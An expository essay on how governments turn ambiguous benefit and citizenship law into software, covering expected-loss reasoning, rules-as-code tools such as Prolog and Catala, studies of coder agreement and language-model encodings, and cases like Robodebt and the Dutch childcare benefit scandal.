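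One way to choose between paying, refusing and referring a claim is to compare their expected losses, the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. Suppose the authority thinks "earned" is the right reading with probability 0.6. A wrong refusal costs £500, because the mother loses £200 and may have to borrow or appeal. A wrong payment costs £200.

| Decision on the mother's March claim | If "earned" is right (0.6) | If "received" is right (0.4) | Expected loss |
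|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £0 | £200 | £80 |
| Refuse | £500 | £0 | £300 |

Paying is clearly better than refusing, but it still costs £80 a claim on average. If a ruling costs £50,000 and settles the question, it is worth seeking when there are more than 50,000 / 80 = 625 claims. If there is a one-in-five chance that the ruling will leave the question open, it saves only £64 a claim on average, and it is worth seeking when there are at least 782 claims.

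Delay raises the number of claims needed to justify a ruling. Elhauge notes that even if courts could send unclear statutes back to the legislature, they would need a default rule in case it did nothing. An authority also needs one for the months it spends waiting for an answer. If it pays claims in the meantime, the ruling saves nothing on them unless the authority can reopen them, so the 625 claims needed to recover the ruling's cost must come afterwards. If it holds the claims instead, families wait. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive before the ruling and each delay costs a family £30. That adds £30,000, which brings the ruling's total cost to £80,000, and it then pays for itself only above 1,000 claims, including the ones on hold.

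This calculation works because a question of meaning can have one answer for everybody. Once a court decides that income means money earned, the authority can apply that answer to later claims at no extra cost. Questions of fact have to be answered separately for each claim. Suppose the law clearly counts money earned, but payslips often don't show which month a payment belongs to, and each family has a 60% chance of qualifying. As before, paying without checking costs £80 on average, but checking one family's payslip doesn't help with the next. The authority should therefore check a claim if the check costs less than £80, however many claims it has.

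Vague terms fall between the two. A ruling that a 19-year-old student living at home is a dependent child probably also settles the case of an 18-year-old student, but not that of a 19-year-old apprentice. A £50,000 ruling on "dependent" may therefore cover far fewer claims than a ruling on "income".

### One reading in every case

Software also changes how errors add up. Suppose 10,000 families have the same early payday. A program treats them all alike, but if officials decided separately, 60% might pay and 40% might refuse.

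| Who decides 10,000 claims | Loss if "earned" is right | Loss if "received" is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that pays | £0 | £2 million | £0.8 million |
| A program that refuses | £5 million | £0 | £3 million |
| Officials who split 60–40 | £2 million | £1.2 million | £1.68 million |

The program that pays does better on average than the officials. But if a programmer connects "income" to the payment date because it is easier to find, the result is the program that refuses, which has a 60% chance of a £5 million loss. Officials who disagree also make the doubt visible, because two families in the same position can compare letters and ask why only one got the money. If every family receives the same refusal, they may assume the law is clear.

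Independent factual errors don't all happen together like this. If each of the 10,000 families independently had a 60% chance of qualifying, a program that paid them all would make about 4,000 wrongful payments and lose close to £800,000, which the authority could budget for. If every payment depends on the same doubtful reading of the law, the average loss is still £800,000, but the authority has a 60% chance of losing nothing and a 40% chance of losing £2 million.

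### Where the numbers come from

The 0.6 could be the chance that the enactors intended "earned", or the chance that a court will choose it. These can differ, and if the enactors never had a view, only the forecast about courts makes sense. Martínez's experiment gives a rough starting point for that forecast, since judges had chosen the reading that most lawyers preferred in 79% of his cases. But that figure is probably too high for a clause that everyone admits is unclear. Disagreement among several language models may also signal doubt.

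Some of the doubt is about which method to use, which is one form of interpretive uncertainty. Suppose an official gives purposivism and textualism equal weight. She is 90% confident that a purposivist would choose "earned", and 30% confident that a textualist would. Her overall probability for "earned" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. She can test the 90% and the 30% by asking lawyers from each school, but not the equal weights, because no experiment shows which method is correct. She could count how often local courts use each method, but then she would again be predicting what judges will do.

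The exact probability matters little here. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that "earned" is right exceeds 200 / (200 + 500), or about 29%. Vermeule discusses ways to choose when people can't state probabilities. One treats the possibilities as equally likely, which gives an expected loss of £100 for paying and £250 for refusing. Another, called maximin, picks the option with the least bad worst case. The worst case is a loss of £200 for paying and £500 for refusing, so both methods favour paying the mother. Vermeule more generally advises judges to follow clear and specific texts and otherwise defer to the agency, but this doesn't help the authority because it is the agency.

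The costs matter much more. If the authority swaps them, making a wrongful payment cost £500 and a wrongful refusal £200, it should pay only when the probability is above 71%, and it would refuse the mother. A finance ministry might defend that ratio by pointing to public trust in the benefits system. A claimants' group might reply that £200 paid by mistake to a poor family is hardly a loss to society, unless the authority demands it back after the family has spent it. The clause doesn't settle this argument, so whoever sets the costs makes a policy choice.

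The authority can't avoid weighing the two mistakes against each other, because a program that always follows the more probable reading treats them as equally bad, whether or not its designers meant it to. Elhauge would presumably use the legislature's own view of how bad each mistake is, but the authority would have to estimate that too. It would be better for the legislature to set the weights, or at least for a minister to publish them where legislators can object.

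Even when the costs of errors are agreed, the program can make inconsistent decisions if it applies them one claim at a time. The neighbour qualifies only if "received" is the correct reading, so paying her has an expected loss of 0.6 × £200 = £120 and refusing her has an expected loss of 0.4 × £500 = £200. The program would therefore pay both her and the mother, although one of them is certainly not entitled to the money. To stay within the law, the authority has to choose one reading and add up the expected losses for everyone it affects. For one mother and one neighbour, the expected loss is £280 if the program counts money earned and £420 if it counts money received. But if there are more than 2.75 such neighbours for every such mother, counting money received has the lower expected loss.

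## Writing law as code

Once an authority has chosen a reading of the law, someone has to write it as a program, which requires further choices. Lawyers call such a program an encoding. The movement to publish or even draft laws in a form that computers can run is called rules as code. Some of its supporters hope that software will apply the encoded rules to people's cases. Others, as Diver explains in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, mainly want to help drafters catch contradictions and broken cross-references before a bill becomes law.

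### A citizenship law in Prolog

The best-known early encoding is the one that Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. Their version of section 1(1) was roughly this:

```
x is a British citizen if
    x was born in the UK on date d, and
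    the Act was in force on d, and
    a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK on d
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is and works backwards through the conditions. It looks for facts or further rules that establish each condition, and asks the user about anything it can't find. The user can ask why the program needs an answer and how it reached its result.

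The team had to keep revising its first version of the rule because later sections of the Act affected it. For example, the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so the team had to attach a date to every mention of "parent". They worked by trial and error and thought this unavoidable. There is no way to prove that a specification follows from a statute, as a programmer can prove that a program follows from its specification.

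They expected trouble from vague terms such as "good character", and dealt with them by giving qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They found less ambiguity than they had feared, and could usually identify the intended reading "with little difficulty". But they had picked an easy statute, which was mostly self-contained and so new that no court had interpreted it. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, object that the team treated questions of interpretation as programming problems.

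One of those problems shows how a programming convention can reverse a law's effect. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false. This works well for most exceptions, since it is reasonable to assume that an exception doesn't apply if there is no sign that it does. But if nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program can't prove that either parent qualifies. It concludes that neither does, takes this as showing the contrary, and denies citizenship to the very baby the Act was meant to help. The team had to rewrite the rule so that the program would refuse citizenship only after someone had identified both parents and established that neither qualified.

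Any program that treats missing data as a negative answer can make this mistake. Universal credit also counts income as nil when an employer sends no report, but ministers had put that rule in the regulations. Prolog treats missing data this way by default, and a programmer may not notice that this affects the outcome.

### Rules, exceptions and priorities

Many later projects use defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that one rule can defeat another, and "deontic" means that the logic can express duties and permissions. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, define a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a priority relation that ranks some rules above others. There are three types of rule:

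- A strict rule, written A → B, means that B always follows from A.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, means that B follows from A unless something defeats it.
- A defeater, A ⇝ B, can block the opposite of B but can't establish B by itself.

A statement holds if it is a fact. Otherwise, it holds only if its opposite is not a fact and at least one rule for it, other than a defeater, has all its conditions met. Every rule for the opposite must also either have a condition that fails or be outranked by a rule for the statement whose conditions are all met.

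If two rules reach opposite conclusions and nobody has ranked them, the logic draws neither conclusion. Consider again the older statute that bars households with savings above £16,000 from income-related support:

```
G:  low income, dependent child   ⇒  O(pay)
S:  savings above £16,000         ⇒  O(not pay)
```

The O marks a duty, so O(not pay) forbids payment. A family with £1,100 a month in wages and £20,000 in the bank meets the conditions of both rules. Without a ranking, the program finds no duty to pay and no duty to refuse. If an encoder adds that S outranks G, the program finds that payment is forbidden. A tester can discover that the ranking is missing, but it takes a lawyer to decide which rule should prevail.

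The logic can also express what follows when someone breaks a duty. An encoder could write that the authority must pay the grant by the end of the month and, if it fails, must pay it later with interest. A rule that only computes the amount due cannot express this second duty.

### The heating grant under both readings

Rule G needs a definition of low income, and this is where the two readings enter. Writing m for a month, the encodings are:

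```
Money received
R1:  received in m is below £1,500     ⇒  low income in m
R2:  received in m is £1,500 or more   ⇒  not low income in m

Money earned
E1:  earned for m is below £1,500      ⇒  low income in m
E2:  earned for m is £1,500 or more    ⇒  not low income in m
```

An authority that has chosen a reading uses G with one of these pairs. An authority could also load both pairs without ranking them. The table shows the results for the mother on £1,100 a month and her neighbour on £1,600, who also has a dependent child. Both are paid April's wages on 31 March.

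| Claim | R rules only | E rules only | Both, unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, March | No grant | £200 | No conclusion about income |
| Mother, April | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| Neighbour, March | No grant | No grant | No grant |
| Neighbour, April | £200 | No grant | No conclusion about income |

With both pairs loaded, the program decides every claim on which the readings agree and reaches no conclusion on the others. The authority could therefore pay or refuse most applicants automatically and refer only the disputed months. Even if two readings favoured the grant and only one opposed it, the program would reach no conclusion until someone ranked them.

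This only works if developers plan for it. In March the program hasn't established a duty to pay the mother, so a payment system that looks only for established duties will refuse her, just as the Prolog program refused the baby. A lost payslip also leaves the program without a conclusion, because no income rule can apply. The software should therefore check whether the income rules conflicted, in which case the authority needs a ruling, or whether none applied, in which case it needs the payslip.

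### Code beside the statute

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and then its exceptions, while programs often test for special cases first and finish with the general rule. Section 121 of the US tax code begins by exempting the profit from selling a home that the seller has owned and lived in for two of the past five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exemption for anyone who has already used it within two years. A programmer who rearranges these paragraphs into one set of nested conditions may get the law right, but a lawyer will struggle to match the code to the paragraphs. An amendment to one paragraph may also require changes in several places in the code.

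*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed to avoid this rearrangement. Each paragraph of the statute has its own piece of code, and lawyers and programmers can read the two together. The code for the general rule can come first and the exceptions later, but the program checks the exceptions before it uses the general rule. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces that of the general rule. If two apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error.

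For the heating grant, a lawyer would see the clause and, directly below it, a definition such as "income is the sum of all wages with a payment date in the month". This makes the chosen interpretation much easier to notice than in the one-line program. But a lawyer who has never thought about early paydays might still find the definition sensible.

Programmers must interpret even ordinary words. In the 2021 version of Catala, a length of time was always a number of days, so the programmer had to decide what "two years" meant. Someone who lived in a home for exactly 730 days qualifies if it means 730 days, but is a day short if it means two calendar years and one of them contained a 29 February.

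Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that the main steps in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language are correct. The proof covers only the translation, so a wrong definition of income in the Catala code would end up in the payment system. They also encoded the French rules on family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation, which is good evidence that the method catches some errors in practice.

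They think it suits tax, benefits and pensions because these laws generally leave little to human judgment. That is true of most of the arithmetic, but judges disagreed about what the regulation in the Johnson case meant, even though it defined a benefit calculation.

### What to do with an unclear term

The simplest approach is to choose one meaning and encode it. Everyone with the same facts then gets the same answer, and a court can examine the choice if someone has recorded it. But the code doesn't show the alternative. Sergot's team, for example, had to decide when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. They thought the Act implied the date of birth, but chose the day someone finds the baby because nobody may know when it was born. They explained this in their article, and it probably makes little difference. But a programmer who copied the rule without reading the article wouldn't know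 there had been a choice.

An authority can instead keep the term out of the code and have an official decide how it applies. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (2024), Perron, a lawyer and developer at Canada's public service school, and Logie, who drafts federal legislation, recommend this for flexible terms such as a "reasonable" time. This preserves the discretion the enactors granted and lets officials follow new court decisions without waiting for new software. But it takes more staff time, and officials may disagree with each other. The wording of the question put to the official can also settle what the authority wanted to leave open. If the on-screen question is "Was she paid £1,500 or more in March?", even a careful official has no opportunity to consider what she earned rather than what she was paid.

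Perron and Logie also suggest writing separate code for each reading of a disputed rule. The authority can run both versions on last year's claims and count the households that would get different amounts. It could then judge whether a £50,000 ruling is worth seeking. But the number of versions grows quickly. Ten terms with two meanings each give 1,024 combinations, and Burdon and colleagues mention a two-sentence provision in which a researcher found 48 readings based on sentence structure alone. The authority also still has to choose one version to calculate payments.

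Of these approaches, only drafting the law and the code together makes it possible to ask the people enacting the law what they mean. New Zealand's Better Rules project, as Diver describes it, puts policy staff, legislative drafters and software developers on one team. A developer on such a team would need to know which date counts for wages, and the drafter could add a definition before the vote. Home Office officials who had helped draft the British Nationality Act saw this possibility when Sergot's team showed them the program in January 1984.

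But this doesn't help with laws already in force, and the sponsors of a ballot measure would have to do it before they start collecting signatures. The developer's question can also break up a compromise that depended on leaving "income" undefined. Drafters may also replace a flexible standard with a fixed rule because the rule is easier to program.

If the legislature enacts only the English text, the code has roughly the status of guidance, and a court can reject it. If it enacts both the text and the code, courts will need a rule for cases where the two differ. Diver adds that a legislature can't decide in advance what its rules will mean once people dispute them.

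### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, Australian researchers tested how much people's encodings of the same law differ. Three legally trained research assistants spent up to 7.5 hours encoding four sections of the country's Copyright Act, which allow fair dealing with a work for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They couldn't discuss the task. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on key terms for a different set of sections, which they then encoded separately.

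The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms or rules that two coders shared by the average number they had written. They compared the files as submitted and again after tidying them, mainly by standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

| Average similarity | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
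| Rules as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Some increase from 4.27% to 57.64% was almost guaranteed, because everyone started the second week with the same list of terms. The second week's sections may also have been easier to encode alike, because they define what copyright covers and what infringes it, while the first week's exceptions contain phrases like "sufficient acknowledgement". With only three coders, and no comparison group that skipped the meeting, it's impossible to say how much the meeting helped. Tidying alone raised the first week's figure to almost 40%, so much of the original difference between the coders' versions was in how they named things.

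The low figures for rules are also hard to interpret, because one coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another might write it as two, with identical results for every user. Running each person's code on the same cases and comparing the answers would have been more informative.

Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the code was legally correct. One assistant merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two activities separately. If all three had merged them, their programs would have been more similar, but none could have recorded that an activity was research but not study. Coders in Australia also can't ask a court for the right answer beforehand, because the constitution prevents courts from advising on a law's meaning when there is no actual dispute.

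### How often encoded cases go wrong

Cristani and colleagues tested encodings on cases. Fourteen people, some of them lawyers, each encoded seven Italian legal texts. They also encoded invented cases based on one another's texts, and a second group ran these through a reasoning program. The average error rate was 6%, and a page of law took about two hours to encode. At that speed, one person would need about 480 hours to encode the Italian Criminal Code.

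The researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable, but they tested it under favorable conditions. They chose the fourteen from thirty people after a trial in which those fourteen encoded everything correctly, and let them consult each other and revise their work before the cases arrived. They acknowledge that the error rate would probably rise if the people encoding the cases had not also encoded the laws.

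Some of the examples also show how much interpretation remains. In one case, a man poisons the brother who has mistreated him for years. One participant thought the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which might cancel the use of poison as an aggravating circumstance but probably not the premeditation. Another example encodes the Italian article on homicide, which requires at least 21 years in prison, but the published code sets the sentence at exactly 21 years.

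### Three ways of thinking about a rule

Burdon and colleagues think coders should be explicit about how they interpret a law. In their own project, three legally trained coders encoded a 2019 Australian statute and the regulator's guide to it. The statute requires companies to specify which consumers a financial product is meant for. It mixes precise rules with broad principles, and the coders often found that a plain reading didn't produce a definite answer.

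The team organised their choices using three mindsets from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. Someone with a technocratic mindset looks for a technological way to achieve the rule's purpose. For the heating grant, they might use payment dates because the data already exist. A coherentist tries to keep the law consistent and stable, so they would check how the rest of the statute and related laws use "income". Someone with a regulatory-instrumental mindset considers whether the rule achieves its policy aim. They would probably favour money earned, because it directs help to families with low wages.

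The mindsets don't show which of these people is right. They overlap with the disagreement between textualists and purposivists, and a coder who can choose a mindset for each clause has a lot of freedom. Their main benefit is that a reviewer can see why a coder chose the payment date. The code looks the same whether the reason was "the data were available" or "three related statutes use this definition", but the first is a much weaker legal reason.

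### Faithful to the words or to the effect

Legal translators have long argued over a similar problem. A literal translation stays close to the words and sentence structure of the original. A functional translation departs from them where necessary for courts to reach the same results in both languages. Under a third model, two drafters write both versions together, so neither is a translation of the other.

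An encoding can be faithful to a statute's structure or to its legal effect. Catala keeps the structure of the statute, which makes the code easier to check but doesn't ensure that it has the same legal effect as the text. To get the right effect, programmers may need to add conditions that appear nowhere in the statute, and then a reader can't verify the code just by comparing it with the text.

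Perron and Logie ran into this when they encoded the definition of "navigable water" in a Canadian statute that protects boat traffic. They used Blawx, a tool that lets lawyers build rules by dragging blocks on a screen. The definition and two related provisions fill about half a page. The English and French versions of Canadian federal law have equal authority, so Perron and Logie had to consider both.

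One of the related provisions states that "for greater certainty" the definition does not include artificial irrigation channels or drainage ditches. By convention, Canadian drafters use that phrase to clarify something the law already implies, but Perron and Logie decided that this provision changed the definition and encoded it as an exception. A colleague who knew the Act well pointed out that some irrigation channels are as large as ordinary navigable waters and work in much the same way, so a court might count them as navigable. In response, the pair limited the exception to channels that don't resemble navigable water.

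The final code may well be closer to what a court would decide, but it is further from the statute's wording, which excludes artificial irrigation channels without qualification. Someone who depends on that exclusion could reasonably complain that two lawyers added a condition Parliament never voted on. Perron and Logie think their reading is likely correct but say further research could change it. They describe the encoding as a supplement to the statute, not an official interpretation.

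Blawx does help with the problem of the abandoned baby, because it has separate blocks for "it is false that" and "there is no evidence that". One part of the definition covers water with no public access and at least two owners along its banks. The pair required the absence of public access to be a known fact, so missing information about access can't satisfy the condition. They also used the program to list every way a body of water could be navigable. It found twelve, along with sixteen ways a body of water might not be navigable. A drafter could check these lists for unwanted results before amending the law.

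The pair tested the program on the Ottawa River and an invented irrigation channel and found its answers and explanations accurate, which shows that it correctly applied the rules they had written. But the earlier version would also have passed a test on an ordinary small channel, and it took a colleague with specialist knowledge to think of large channels.

### Encodings written by language models

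Encoding takes two hours a page, so giving the work to a language model is appealing. Perron and Logie suggested in December 2024 that within a few years models might produce good first drafts for lawyers to check. In May 2025, Cristani and colleagues called attempts at automatic translation "quite disappointing so far", but gave no figures. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that assessment may be out of date.

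Better programming won't necessarily produce better readings of the law. A model could write code for the heating grant that runs without errors but connects "income" to the wrong date. An ordinary accuracy test might barely reveal the mistake. Suppose 2 of 100 test households have an early payday that changes their result. A program based on the wrong reading would get only those two wrong. A program based on the right reading, but with two unrelated errors, would also score 98%, but only the first program would fail every family with that kind of payday.

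A useful test would therefore include many cases with conflicting plausible readings and report the results for those cases separately. It should also check for mistakes that people have already made or narrowly avoided, such as treating unknown facts as false, turning a minimum into an exact figure, or missing an exception that appears several paragraphs later. The model should get credit for pointing out that a term has two meanings. Otherwise, it would score better by choosing one meaning and producing a finished program than by warning about the ambiguity.

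An authority could also ask a model to encode the same clause several times and run all the versions on the same households. If some versions pay the mother for March and others don't, the authority has found an ambiguity before any family is affected. It learns less if all the versions agree, because the model's training may lead it to interpret the clause the same way each time, much as the three Australian coders shared a list of terms.

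Checking a draft could take less time than writing one, but the reviewer would need as much knowledge of the subject as the person who spotted the large irrigation channels. A model can also help explain the results after the encoding is finished. Perron and Logie asked ChatGPT 4o mini to summarize an explanation that Blawx had produced for the Ottawa River, and they found the summary largely accurate. The lawyers' code had already determined the legal result, so the model only had to put it into plain English.

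## Cases in which the automated rule was not the enacted rule

Several governments have used software to apply rules that their legislatures never passed. This can happen in four ways. The code may contradict a law that is clear about the case, or adopt one reading of a law that people could reasonably read differently. It may also follow the text exactly but produce a result that few would defend, or impose a condition that the law doesn't contain. Cases don't always fit into one group, but the differences affect who can fix the problem. A programmer can correct code that contradicts the law, but fixing a bad result that comes from the text itself takes a new regulation or statute.

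### A year's pay spread over fortnights

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Social Security Act 1991 clearly required the government to test income fortnight by fortnight, so someone with irregular work could be due a different amount each time (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). The software instead took a person's pay from tax office records covering a longer period, divided it evenly between the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't explain why, the system raised a debt.

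Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, has no income for the other 13 fortnights of the year, and claims the full benefit. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
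|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Total benefit due | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Total benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly but still appears to owe A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

The system often averaged wages over the period of employment that the employer had given, rather than over a full year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). If this woman's employer had given the right dates, the software would have put all her wages in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give a period shorter than the financial year.

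Correct dates would not have helped a casual worker who earned A$3,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. She would have been due A$500 for the second fortnight, but averaging her income to A$1,500 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit to zero in both. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit for the first, but her average of A$100 is low enough that she loses nothing.

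Officials had compared tax records with benefit claims for years before Robodebt. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and reviewed about 20,000 files a year by checking records, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and left it to recipients to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to use income averaging for most recipients.

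The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews official decisions had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. The government kept using the method and didn't appeal to a court to settle the question. In November 2019 it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. In a later class action, it also admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. As a result, no court had to rule on a serious defence of the method in either case.

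The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a further payment of A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action tried to appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed to a larger one. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation (Beach, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

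Most claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law to exempt the money from tax and income tests, and says that victims should receive it before the end of 2026. The judgment gives later estimated dates for the final payments, February 2027 for fixed payments and the end of July 2028 for individually assessed ones.

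### The same clause in a harder case

The rule that Robodebt contradicted was itself unclear in some cases until Australia's highest court settled the question in 2026. Until December 2020, the law on youth allowance, a benefit for students and young jobseekers, counted income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". Matthew Chaplin received the allowance while working irregular hours at a grocery store. His benefit fortnights began on Thursdays and his working weeks on Mondays. In August 2014 he received A$473.55 for a working week that spanned two benefit fortnights, and his payslip didn't show which days he had worked.

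In the High Court of Australia case *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), everyone agreed that Chaplin earned the money on the days he worked. Chaplin argued that if officials couldn't tell which fortnight he had earned it in, they couldn't count it at all. The department wanted to count it when he received it. A judge in the court below had sided with Chaplin, reasoning that the law should have a "single correct answer" that doesn't depend on what officials know.

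The High Court unanimously preferred the department's reading and held that officials must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it. The judges could not believe that the legislature meant officials to ignore money they knew the person had received. They also described the provision as a set of instructions to the person making the calculation, so the answer can depend on the evidence that person has.

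A programmer would therefore need to record what the authority knows about each payment, as well as the payment itself, because a timesheet found later could move the same wages to a different fortnight. This doesn't justify Robodebt's averaging, because a total for the year doesn't show that any money arrived in a particular fortnight. The clause was clear enough to rule out averaging but left room for honest disagreement about Chaplin's payslip. Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) has since added further rules on apportioning income.

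### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch parents can receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. The law based the benefit on the parents' income and childcare costs, and another provision said that a parent who had been overpaid owed the amount to be recovered "in full". For most of the 2010s, the authority decided that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid all her costs was entitled to nothing.

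Suppose childcare cost €10,000 in a year, the benefit covered 80%, and the parent could prove she had paid €9,000. Under the authority's reading, she had to repay the whole €8,000 advance. If the benefit instead covered 80% of what she could prove she had paid, she would be entitled to €7,200 and owe €800.

The words "in full" don't settle which of these is right, because they apply only after someone has worked out how much she was overpaid. But the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes, accepted the authority's reading for years. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position and held that the authority could base the benefit on the costs a parent had shown she paid, and could recover less than the full overpayment after weighing the consequences for the family. The second holding is harder to reconcile with "in full", although the provision described what parents owed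 without expressly requiring the authority to collect all of it.

Until that day, a programmer who asked whether the all-or-nothing rule was lawful would have found that the country's highest authority on the question had upheld it. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed the tax authority and the courts, and blamed the legislature for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, though not all for the same reason.

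Many accounts of the scandal concentrate on a separate problem, an algorithm that scored applications for risk. The score helped decide which parents officials would investigate, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found that use of nationality discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The all-or-nothing reading determined how much a parent owed after officials found a missing receipt. If officials had chosen files at random, a parent who couldn't account for €1,000 would still have lost €8,000. Under the 2019 reading with the same biased score, she would have owed €800, but officials would still have investigated foreign parents disproportionately.

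### Two rulings on universal credit

The Court of Appeal decided two separate questions in Danielle Johnson's case about double paydays. She and the other claimants lost on the question of what the regulation meant. The software had correctly counted both wages, because officials had no power to move a payment to the month it belonged to.

The court also had to decide whether the minister had acted lawfully in leaving the regulation unchanged. English courts rarely find a minister's choice irrational, and they give ministers particular latitude over benefits. Lady Justice Rose nevertheless concluded that "no reasonable" minister would have struck the balance this way.

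Taken together, the two rulings mean that the program correctly implemented the regulation, so a tester comparing them line by line would have found no bug. The minister acted unlawfully by failing to deal with a problem she knew about. Fixing it required a new regulation, which only she could make.

Even after that ruling, a harsh result of monthly assessment can be lawful. Sharon Pantellerisco was paid every four weeks, so in 11 months of the year the software counted 28 days' pay as a month's earnings. This put her below the earnings level that would have exempted her from a cap on benefits, although she would have reached it if she had been paid monthly for the same hours. The High Court also found this result irrational, but the Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2021. A designer could hardly have predicted from the wording alone which of the two results the courts would accept.

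### Conditions that nobody enacted

Colorado introduced a computer system for its public benefits in September 2004. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One of these rules affected women with breast or cervical cancer. A federal law passed in 2000 let states give free treatment through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to uninsured women under 65 whose cancer had been found through a public screening scheme. The scheme served women on low incomes, but Medicaid set no further limits on income or savings for this group. Colorado's software applied such limits and refused patients who qualified.

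Another of the incorrect rules denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. Citron attributes hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations to the system as a whole. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let people comment on it before adopting it, and her main legal objection is that the programmers had in effect made new rules without doing so. Officials who relied on the screen had little reason to suspect this. A lawsuit over the system ended in a settlement, so no judge reviewed the rules individually.

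In South Africa, the extra condition was partly in the regulations. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults of working age who have almost no income. The constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, and Parliament left it to the minister to set the rules for who qualifies for this grant. Her regulations set the income limit at R624 a month. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and several government databases, and refused the grant if more than R624 had come into an account that month.

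But money can pass through a poor person's account without making her better off. She may have borrowed it, or be holding it for a neighbour who has no account. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled these automated checks unlawful in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign by grant recipients. The judge narrowed the regulations' broad definitions of income and financial support so that an occasional gift would no longer count. He also objected to rules that made people apply online and barred new evidence on appeal.

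The software was therefore closer to the regulations than Colorado's had been to federal law. Comparing the code with the regulations would have caught some mistakes, such as an outdated database that still listed someone as employed, but not the treatment of every deposit as income, because the regulations defined income that broadly. The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends a court's orders, so winning the case did not by itself stop the checks.

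### Causes, and why there is no error rate

Courts and inquiries can force governments to produce documents, so their findings are good evidence of how particular mistakes happened. In Colorado, programmers mistranslated the rules, but more careful programming would not have prevented the Robodebt mistake. The social services department's own lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By March the draft Cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether they need a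 change in the law and include any legal advice on the point.

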